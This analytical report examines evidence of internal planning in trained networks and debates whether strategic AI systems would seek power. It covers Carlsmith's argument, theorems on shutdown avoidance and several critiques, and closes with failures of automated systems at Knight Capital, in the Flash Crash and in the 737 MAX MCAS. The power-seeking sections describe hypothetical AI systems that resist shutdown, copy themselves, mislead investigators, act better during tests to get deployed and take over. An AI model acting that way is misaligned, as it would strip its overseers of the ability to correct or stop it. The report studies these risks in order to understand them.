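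The cat is a thought experiment, and real cats may well plan some of their hunting. Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about what happens as trained systems get better. Ngo found it plausible that AI could understand the world much better than people do while being less agentic. Yudkowsky thought that the hard problems people want AI to solve are fundamentally search problems, and he would have been surprised if a system solved them without something like search. At the time there was little direct evidence either way, because few people had looked for plans inside a trained network.

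### Looking for plans inside networks

The chess engine Leela normally uses search, but its policy network can propose a move without it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network had learned to look ahead on its own. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller version couldn't, since these seemed most likely to require looking ahead.

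In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network processes a position in 15 stages, called layers, and every layer keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the information on one square with information from a slightly different position to measure how this affected the network's choice of *first* move. When they did this to the square where the player's second move would land, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's own square and the square where the two positions differed, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

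They also found a connection that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to take a 50% probability down to 18% or lower. Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. It identified the player's second move 92% of the time, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

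Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

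Researchers have a more complete account of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

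For each square of the maze, their probes could read from the network whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate.

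Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans by adding the patterns their probes had found to its internal activity. They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the network would normally take the short one. The added patterns made the player walk the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and push a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength did so in 4% to 34%.

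Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network has a set of channels for each direction, and strong activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Wiping what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 channels that hold no routes lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers used this understanding to make a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 one, by strengthening the connections that extend routes.

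Each of these steps is as simple as a reflex, but together they find routes and reject the ones that fail. The network is therefore a local planner, even though its developers trained it with a model-free method. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They point out that its internal measure of a good plan differs from the reward it was trained on. Training took away 0.1 points for every step, but the activity that represents a route doesn't get weaker as the route gets longer. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first. This mismatch does no harm in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues leave open whether networks of any design would learn to plan in any environment, and routes are unusually easy to represent in a maze.

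Some language models also prepare for what comes later. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined one of the company's own models as it completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers found words that rhyme with "grab it" in the model's internal activity as early as the line break, and that the model then wrote the second line so that it would end in "rabbit". Anthropic had previously guessed that the model was writing word by word without much forethought.

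*What's the plan?* (2026) extends this to many models with a simpler method. It counts a model as planning only if the rhyme is already present at the end of the first line and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Adding a particular pattern to a model's activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme, for instance to words in "-ight", and the words before it. The method also worked on answers to questions. The paper calls this kind of planning a universal mechanism, which is a strong claim to base on two tasks where the important word comes in a predictable place. The experiments show that a later word can affect earlier ones. A model could do this by settling on one rhyme and writing towards it, without comparing several possible lines or representing anything beyond the end of the sentence.

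### Where habits do the work

Other networks get the right answers without any general procedure. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic was done by a collection of heuristics rather than a general method for adding numbers. For 47 + 36, for example, one rule might favour answers in the eighties because the inputs are near 50 and 35. Another might favour answers ending in 3 because one input ends in 7 and the other in 6. Only 83 satisfies both rules, so a network could find the answer without adding the numbers. A large enough collection of such rules could answer most everyday sums and still fail on numbers much longer than those in training. However, researchers have found a general algorithm in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

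A similar dispute arose over a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never shown a board, but researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that it had learned how the game works. Later analysis suggested that it reconstructs the board with a very large number of narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and moves, where a person would use one rule for flipping discs. A network can therefore have an accurate internal picture of the board without using a general rule to produce it. Jenner and colleagues also note that keeping track of the present board is different from looking ahead.

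A network can even look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues (revised 2026) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working normally. A probe could still read the player's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Almost half of the failed puzzles end in checkmate.

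The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers have a bias toward safe moves, which helps in ordinary games. They altered the activity of a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully establish it. In a broader set of puzzles, the altered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so part of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive, which puzzles tend to reward.

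They also checked whether training on these positions would have taught Leela to play the safe move. It would not have, because the search that supplies Leela's training data puts 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The positions probably never came up in training, so the habit was not corrected there. With enough time to search, the complete program still finds the right move.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network solved, so they could not have found these failures. Their evidence of look-ahead is still valid, but it can't show how often look-ahead determines the move.

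### What new situations reveal

Researchers found positions in which Go programs that beat every professional make mistakes a moderately good player would notice, and amateurs who learned to set up such positions have beaten the programs. Strong players rarely create the formations involved, so the programs had little chance to learn about them. In the games they lost, the programs were searching ahead as well as matching patterns, but their search relied on a trained network to judge positions, and the network misjudged these ones.

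Failure in unfamiliar territory therefore doesn't prove that a system can't plan, and success on a new position is only weak evidence that it can. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays well in positions that nobody has reached before because those positions resemble its training examples closely enough. A more informative test changes what the actions lead to, as in the earlier choice between left and right. If a tournament announced that any player who gives check loses at once, a programmer could add the rule to a search program, but the network would need new training examples to stop favouring checks that are strong under the normal rules.

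People who assess an AI system's risks face the same difficulty, usually with less control over the rules. A search program and a network trained on its answers could choose the same action in every familiar case, so a long record of good behaviour may not show which one is running. In a new situation, the network will probably repeat a response that no longer fits, which can cause an accident if it controls something dangerous. The search program may find an action that serves its objective but that nobody has seen it take, possibly one its operators would have forbidden. To predict either outcome, an assessor has to vary the consequences of the system's actions. Whether heuristics alone could amount to power-seeking is a separate question.

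Examining the system's internal workings can help, as it did with Sokoban. But a test may also miss an ability that is present but doesn't affect behaviour. Leela's network could find winning sacrifices, yet it didn't play them until somebody weakened its preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues warn that hidden abilities in deployed models might also appear when conditions change, or when a user deliberately looks for inputs that bring them out.

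## The argument that strategic systems are the graver danger

Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build strategic systems with advanced capability.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
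4. Some of the systems people use will meet situations in which they do seek power, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. This implies a probability of about 8% that the other five premises all hold if such systems become possible. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

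The third premise depends on how developers give AI systems their goals. Developers usually can't state exactly what they want, so they reward something that tends to accompany it, such as approval from people who rate the system's work. Approval becomes a less reliable guide when the raters can't follow what the system is doing. If raters penalise a system for lying, it may learn not to lie or to tell only the lies they don't catch, and the ratings would look the same in both cases.

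To explain why people would use a system they had reason to distrust, Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. The chimps work for food and entertainment, and they can design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections for their users. They cooperate in the laboratory, but once a pandemic breaks out or a rival starts using its own chimps, it becomes very hard to keep them there. Each new use gives them more influence, and eventually some may find they can get more food by taking control than by working.

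### From a bad goal to a contest for power

Carlsmith thinks of power partly as having options. A planner with more options is more likely to have one that leads to a result it prefers. Following Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, two early writers on instrumental convergence, he adds three aims to self-preservation and gaining resources: keeping the planner's goal unchanged, becoming more capable and developing technology.

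His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm in town B, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The danger is much greater if the system starts to seek power. To serve the same flawed goal, it might hack into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or stop its operators from taking away its control of the grid.

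A strategic system with this flaw might never consider such plans, perhaps because its training discouraged them. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and says it would be very good news. But he suspects it would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option while understanding the world well enough to see it.

A strategic system could work against its operators' attempts to stop it by copying itself to other machines, misleading investigators, or paying someone to help. It might also become harder to stop as it gained power. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear leak is passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't change in response to the clean-up.

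Testing is also less reliable for strategic systems, because they might behave better during a test if that would get them deployed. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make clumsy attempts at gaining power, which would serve as warnings. More capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so people might see fewer attempts and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

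A system that seeks power may still fail to get it. It may need money, computers, secrecy and human labour, and the people trying to stop it would probably have AI systems of their own.

### The correction argument

The same contrast leads Carlsmith to think that AI systems which don't seek power are much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. His reasoning has three steps:

1. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has.
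2. It doesn't resist when people try to stop it.
3. People will therefore notice the harm, contain it and correct it before it becomes existential.

Stated this way, the argument goes further than Carlsmith's own version. He writes that the harm is "more easily limited" by the power the system already has, and that it is much harder to see why people would fail to correct it. He doesn't claim that they can't fail. He concedes that such systems may cause a lot of harm, so the argument isn't reassuring about serious harm short of an existential catastrophe.

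The second premise is true by definition if "resist" means trying to stay in control. But something can be hard to remove without trying to stay. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

The third premise also depends on people being able and willing to correct the problem. Climate change shows how this can fail. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. Carlsmith uses this history to warn that people may not act on early signs of power-seeking AI. But it is also evidence against the third premise, because people who benefit from emissions and governments that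 fail to coordinate are enough to prevent correction, even without a power-seeking system that resists it.

There is another gap in using Carlsmith's argument to show that reflex systems are safe. His conclusion is about systems that don't *seek power*. Applying it to systems that don't *plan* requires assuming that only planners seek power, which might be false.

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, have a related argument. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* summarises it and argues against it. The document is unsigned, but its author links to their own posts under the Twitter name EpistemicHope. According to the summary, non-creative programs, including modern machine learning, follow preset algorithms to solve preset problems. They may pose some risk, but they aren't extremely dangerous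 because they won't be strategic, creative adversaries.

A creative program, by contrast, could invent explanations and criticise them, as people do. The critical rationalists aren't very worried about such a program either. They expect a creative mind to treat its goals as ideas and improve them through criticism, so they would raise and educate it like a child. They accept that a powerful one could get stuck on a bad idea and do a lot of damage before it changed its mind.

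EpistemicHope agrees that an advanced AI's goals would change, but replies that any mind judges a possible goal by the goals it already has. A medical student might give up medicine for a career that would save more lives, but not to paint things orange just because the world would then contain more orange things. So an AI that started out with no concern for people might never reason its way to any. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar reply to the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think that a truly general intelligence would revise its goals until they were rational and ethical. Some people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way, though they were as intelligent as other people.

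The claim about non-creative programs has a different weakness, because a program might be a strategic adversary without being creative in the critical rationalists' sense. AlphaGo outmanoeuvres people at Go without inventing explanations, and the Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody gave it a planning algorithm. A system could also learn a lot about gaining and keeping power from what people have already written, without producing any new theory. EpistemicHope doubts there is a sharp line between narrow and general AI, and worries about people handing important functions of civilisation to powerful AI that isn't general.

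### Do most goals favour power?

The case against strategic systems depends heavily on instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of it for Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds made up of states (possible situations) and actions that move the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each state, and an *optimal policy* earns as much reward as possible.

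A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to its being shut down. The other leads to a room with three doors, and behind each door is a different state in which the agent will stay for good. There are now four possible endings. If we take four different rewards and assign them to the endings in every possible order, we get 24 reward functions. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best ending is behind one of the doors, so the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown. With k doors, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is

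k / (k + 1)

which is 75% for three doors and 99% for 99 doors. The agent doesn't need to fear shutdown for this to happen. Shutdown is just one ending among many, and most reward functions put the best ending somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed. For one toy environment, they showed that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this lower bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of a certain kind would make it best to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

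We can conclude less about real AI systems from these results than the papers' titles suggest. The proofs count every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues point out that the relevant question is whether power helps with the goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will limit those goals. Real systems also don't follow optimal policies. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and a later chapter extends the theory to learned policies. Keeping options open in a small model is also very different from disempowering humanity.

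The last problem is central to the criticism in Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

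Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

The argument also has to show that an AI's goals will be more than slightly wrong. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea wouldn't threaten anybody. To be a threat on the largest scale, it would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, that its only aim was to cure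 cancer quickly, and then put this idea to it. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that modern systems understand instructions too well to make the mistakes simple systems make.

His test shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not what a model would do with a laboratory or control of a computer network. A strategic system with bad goals would also know what people wanted to hear, as Carlsmith points out, so the answer can't distinguish it from a system with good goals. But Thorstad is right that a misunderstood instruction is no longer a convincing example on its own, and that most known cases of a system learning the wrong goal are far too mild to support the third claim.

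### When power is worth the cost

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that extreme power is useful enough to seek. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reports his argument that we should always compare a course of action with its alternatives. Having a lot of power may be better than having none, but it doesn't follow that taking over the world is better than acquiring a moderate amount. A takeover has drawbacks, and a specialised method may achieve the goal more effectively.

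Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI far superior to people could take over without giving up much. They add that some goals are open-ended. An AI told to maximise pleasure could always use more resources, unlike somebody who wants to have fun tonight and has little use for a galaxy's worth. Finally, an AI with a better way to reach its goal could still seek power as well, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

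The first two replies work only for an AI that is already overwhelmingly capable or has an open-ended goal. A moderately capable system with a limited task may have no good reason to attempt a takeover. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Whether a fortune or a small army confers more power, for example, depends on what its owner is trying to do. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

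Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Most don't try to build a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too small to justify the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If AI systems are like this, a weak system's modest behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act after it became much more capable.

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the proposed convergent goals one at a time. Bales and colleagues report that he found some plausible and others not, but they object that his negative results depend on the assumption that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Turner and colleagues' theorem has a similar weakness, so counting possible goals can't settle the question for either side. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, while the dangerous cases probably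 involve a series of them. The difference matters because power gained in one decision can be useful in later ones.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful AI systems would always do whatever best served their goals. A system that did would have a reason to control anything that could help. But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so every real system falls short to some degree. Grace calls such systems *pseudo-agents*. They can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every good opportunity to do so.

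Grace's range starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by a better one that might also open windows. It ends with a system that renovates the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful systems could be near the thermostat end. She describes one that reliably tidies a house using only if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would not search for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and it would not tend to turn itself into a better planner unless some of its rules happened to lead there.

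Her point also applies to systems that plan. An AI that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and develop business strategies without considering how to control customers' brains. Buyers of AI might also prefer such a system, since employers often prefer staff who follow predictable rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI will maximise anything, so Grace's objection doesn't directly refute him. His argument requires only that a system that plans towards a bad goal, and can see that power would help, will usually seek power. He accepts that this prediction may fail for systems that plan only in a loose sense. Grace warns that humans are far from perfect maximisers but still resemble them closely enough to be alarming. Her argument makes dangerous power-seeking less certain, especially in systems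 designed for limited tasks, but it doesn't establish how thoroughly a system must pursue its goals before it becomes dangerous.

### Seeking power without planning

Power-seeking might also come from learned habits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this in answer to researchers who think advanced AI may consist of many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by certain situations, rather than one planner with a fixed goal. This view comes partly from model-free reinforcement learning. The two mainly reply that very capable AI would probably plan anyway, because planning is so flexible and a model-free method can produce a planner, as it did with the Sokoban network.

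They then suppose that the AI system doesn't plan. Training keeps useful habits, and gaining power is often useful, so some of the surviving habits may be ways of gaining power. They add that many people would probably take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some might do so out of learned habit rather than as part of a plan.

Turner and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, because it describes what the best policy does, whether or not the system plans. A table that listed the best action for every state would avoid shutdown as reliably as a planner. The same can happen in training. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team a direct reward for handling the objects. The hiders learned to barricade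 themselves in with blocks. When the seekers started using a ramp to get over the barricade, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith describes the experiment as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources, but isn't sure how much planning was involved. A system could also come to value power for its own sake if having power regularly went along with reward during training.

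So planners are probably not the only systems that seek power, but that doesn't show how much power a system could gain through habit. Training can reinforce grabbing a ramp because the agents play the game many times. It can't reinforce a real-world takeover in the same way, since a successful one would happen only once. Habits learned on small cases would have to carry over to a very large one and keep working while people invented new ways to stop the system. Developers would also penalise any power-seeking they noticed during training.

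Carlsmith sketches an argument of this kind without mentioning planning. If a system brings about a certain outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, we may expect it to do so in a new one too. If power would help there, we may expect it to seek power. He thinks this is weaker than the argument from planning, particularly if the system learned to produce the outcome without any visible power-seeking. Nobody knows to what extent training against visible power-seeking would prevent other power-seeking.

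Suppose, though, that a system's habits were flexible enough to gain it power in unfamiliar situations and against determined opponents. Carlsmith would call this system a planner, because treating it as one would predict its behavior. By this report's definition, it could still be a reflex system. The disagreement about whether a reflex system could take over the world is therefore partly about definitions. Smaller cases are less open to dispute. A system could learn to hoard computing power or avoid interruption without any plan, so an assessor couldn't rule out such behavior by finding no planning inside the system.

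Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that habits may lead to dangerous power-seeking. They think systems that rely on habits may be less prone to extreme power-seeking than general planners, although nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They list AI that follows habits instead of planning as one possible way to reduce the risk of a takeover.

### What AI researchers believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that researchers' opinions tend to form two clusters: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. In the second, people who expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.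 These are correlations between answers, so an individual can hold a mixture of the two views.

The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with five of the statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
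| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The sample is small. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded (10%), and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They make up 9.3% of the sample, but this and the other published shares don't match whole numbers of people out of 111. They do match whole numbers out of 86, which would mean that 25 people didn't state their occupation. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they are probably based on only seven people.

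Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, and suggested that explaining its basic concepts better would help. But worry could instead be the cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The figures for instrumental convergence are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the results put only 63% in the categories "never heard of it" and "heard of it", so the other 37% must at least have heard of it.

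The survey had no questions about planning or strategic awareness, so it doesn't show how many researchers accept Carlsmith's argument. Its results do suggest where they disagree. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but they were much more doubtful that people could always turn it off.

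## Is the harm limited by the power the system was given?

The correction argument starts from the premise that a system which doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has. This is reassuring if that power is small, or if somebody can take it away in time. But people often give reflex systems a lot of power because these systems can act faster than a person, and one may do most of its damage before anybody works out what is happening.

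A rough formula shows what the damage depends on:

damage before a stop = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

It applies whether or not the system plans. A strategic system could lengthen all three times by hiding what it does, misleading the people in charge or resisting the halt. A reflex system does none of this deliberately, but the times may already be too long.

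### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how it happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician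 forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

When trading opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it couldn't detect when an order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were filled but didn't send that information to Power Peg. The program made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 per order. In 45 minutes, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

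Dividing the loss by the time gives an average rate of damage:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This figure is approximate because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

Knight had a chance to notice the error before it did any damage. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up after the open, so a large part of the delay probably came after they had noticed a problem. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the program went on trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one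 attempt to fix it, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. Because the rate of damage can rise like this while people are trying to stop a system, the formula needs an average rate.

An automatic stop could have worked much faster. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block new orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million per minute. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and a 7% loss on $2 million would be $140,000.

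The program stayed within the power it had, as the premise says it must. Knight meant to give it enough power to fill 212 small orders, but actually gave it access to the stock market with no effective limit on the firm's total spending. People who rely on the premise need to know how much power a system really has, which may be far more than anybody intended.

### When several automatic systems react to one another

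Knight's loss came from one firm's program, but in the *Flash Crash* of 6 May 2010, programs from many firms contributed to a fall that none of them would have caused alone. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary.

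Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the fund used human traders and programs that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

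High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. They usually avoid holding many at once, so they soon began reselling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. Most of this volume came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly, which the fund's program could not distinguish from real demand. At a target of 9% of trading volume, 27,000 extra trades would call for about 2,400 more sales, even though the high-frequency traders had absorbed only about 200 contracts.

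The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. This gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause did more good than a person switching off the program could have, because the worst of the fall was over within minutes.

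Automatic safeguards also contributed to a second crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but many firms paused at nearly the same time, and some shares soon had almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Stopping a system can therefore cause harm, especially if other people depend on it and all its counterparts stop too.

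In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in much the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. The total holdings of these traders and of slower intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. So trading that was unremarkable on an ordinary day could not absorb a very large sale. Some of the trading programs may have predicted prices a few seconds ahead, so they were not necessarily all reflex systems. But the crash could have happened without any program having a plan for the market as a whole.

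People still disagree about how much the fund was to blame. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues cite Nanex, a market-data company, which argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately at the available price, and a later study, which found that about half of the fund's orders did. Either way, testing the fund's program alone would not have revealed the danger, because the program's effect depended on how other firms' systems responded.

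### One sensor and two crashes

A reflex-driven flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX killed people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the program, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

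On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

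Pilots could stop MCAS by using two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record that they had used the switches, so the next crew, on flight 610, didn't know. Boeing had also got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Using the switches would have taken seconds, but the crew of flight 610 first had to identify the cause among several confusing alarms, without having been told that MCAS existed. MCAS was public knowledge by the second crash, yet the Ethiopian Airlines pilots couldn't recover either.

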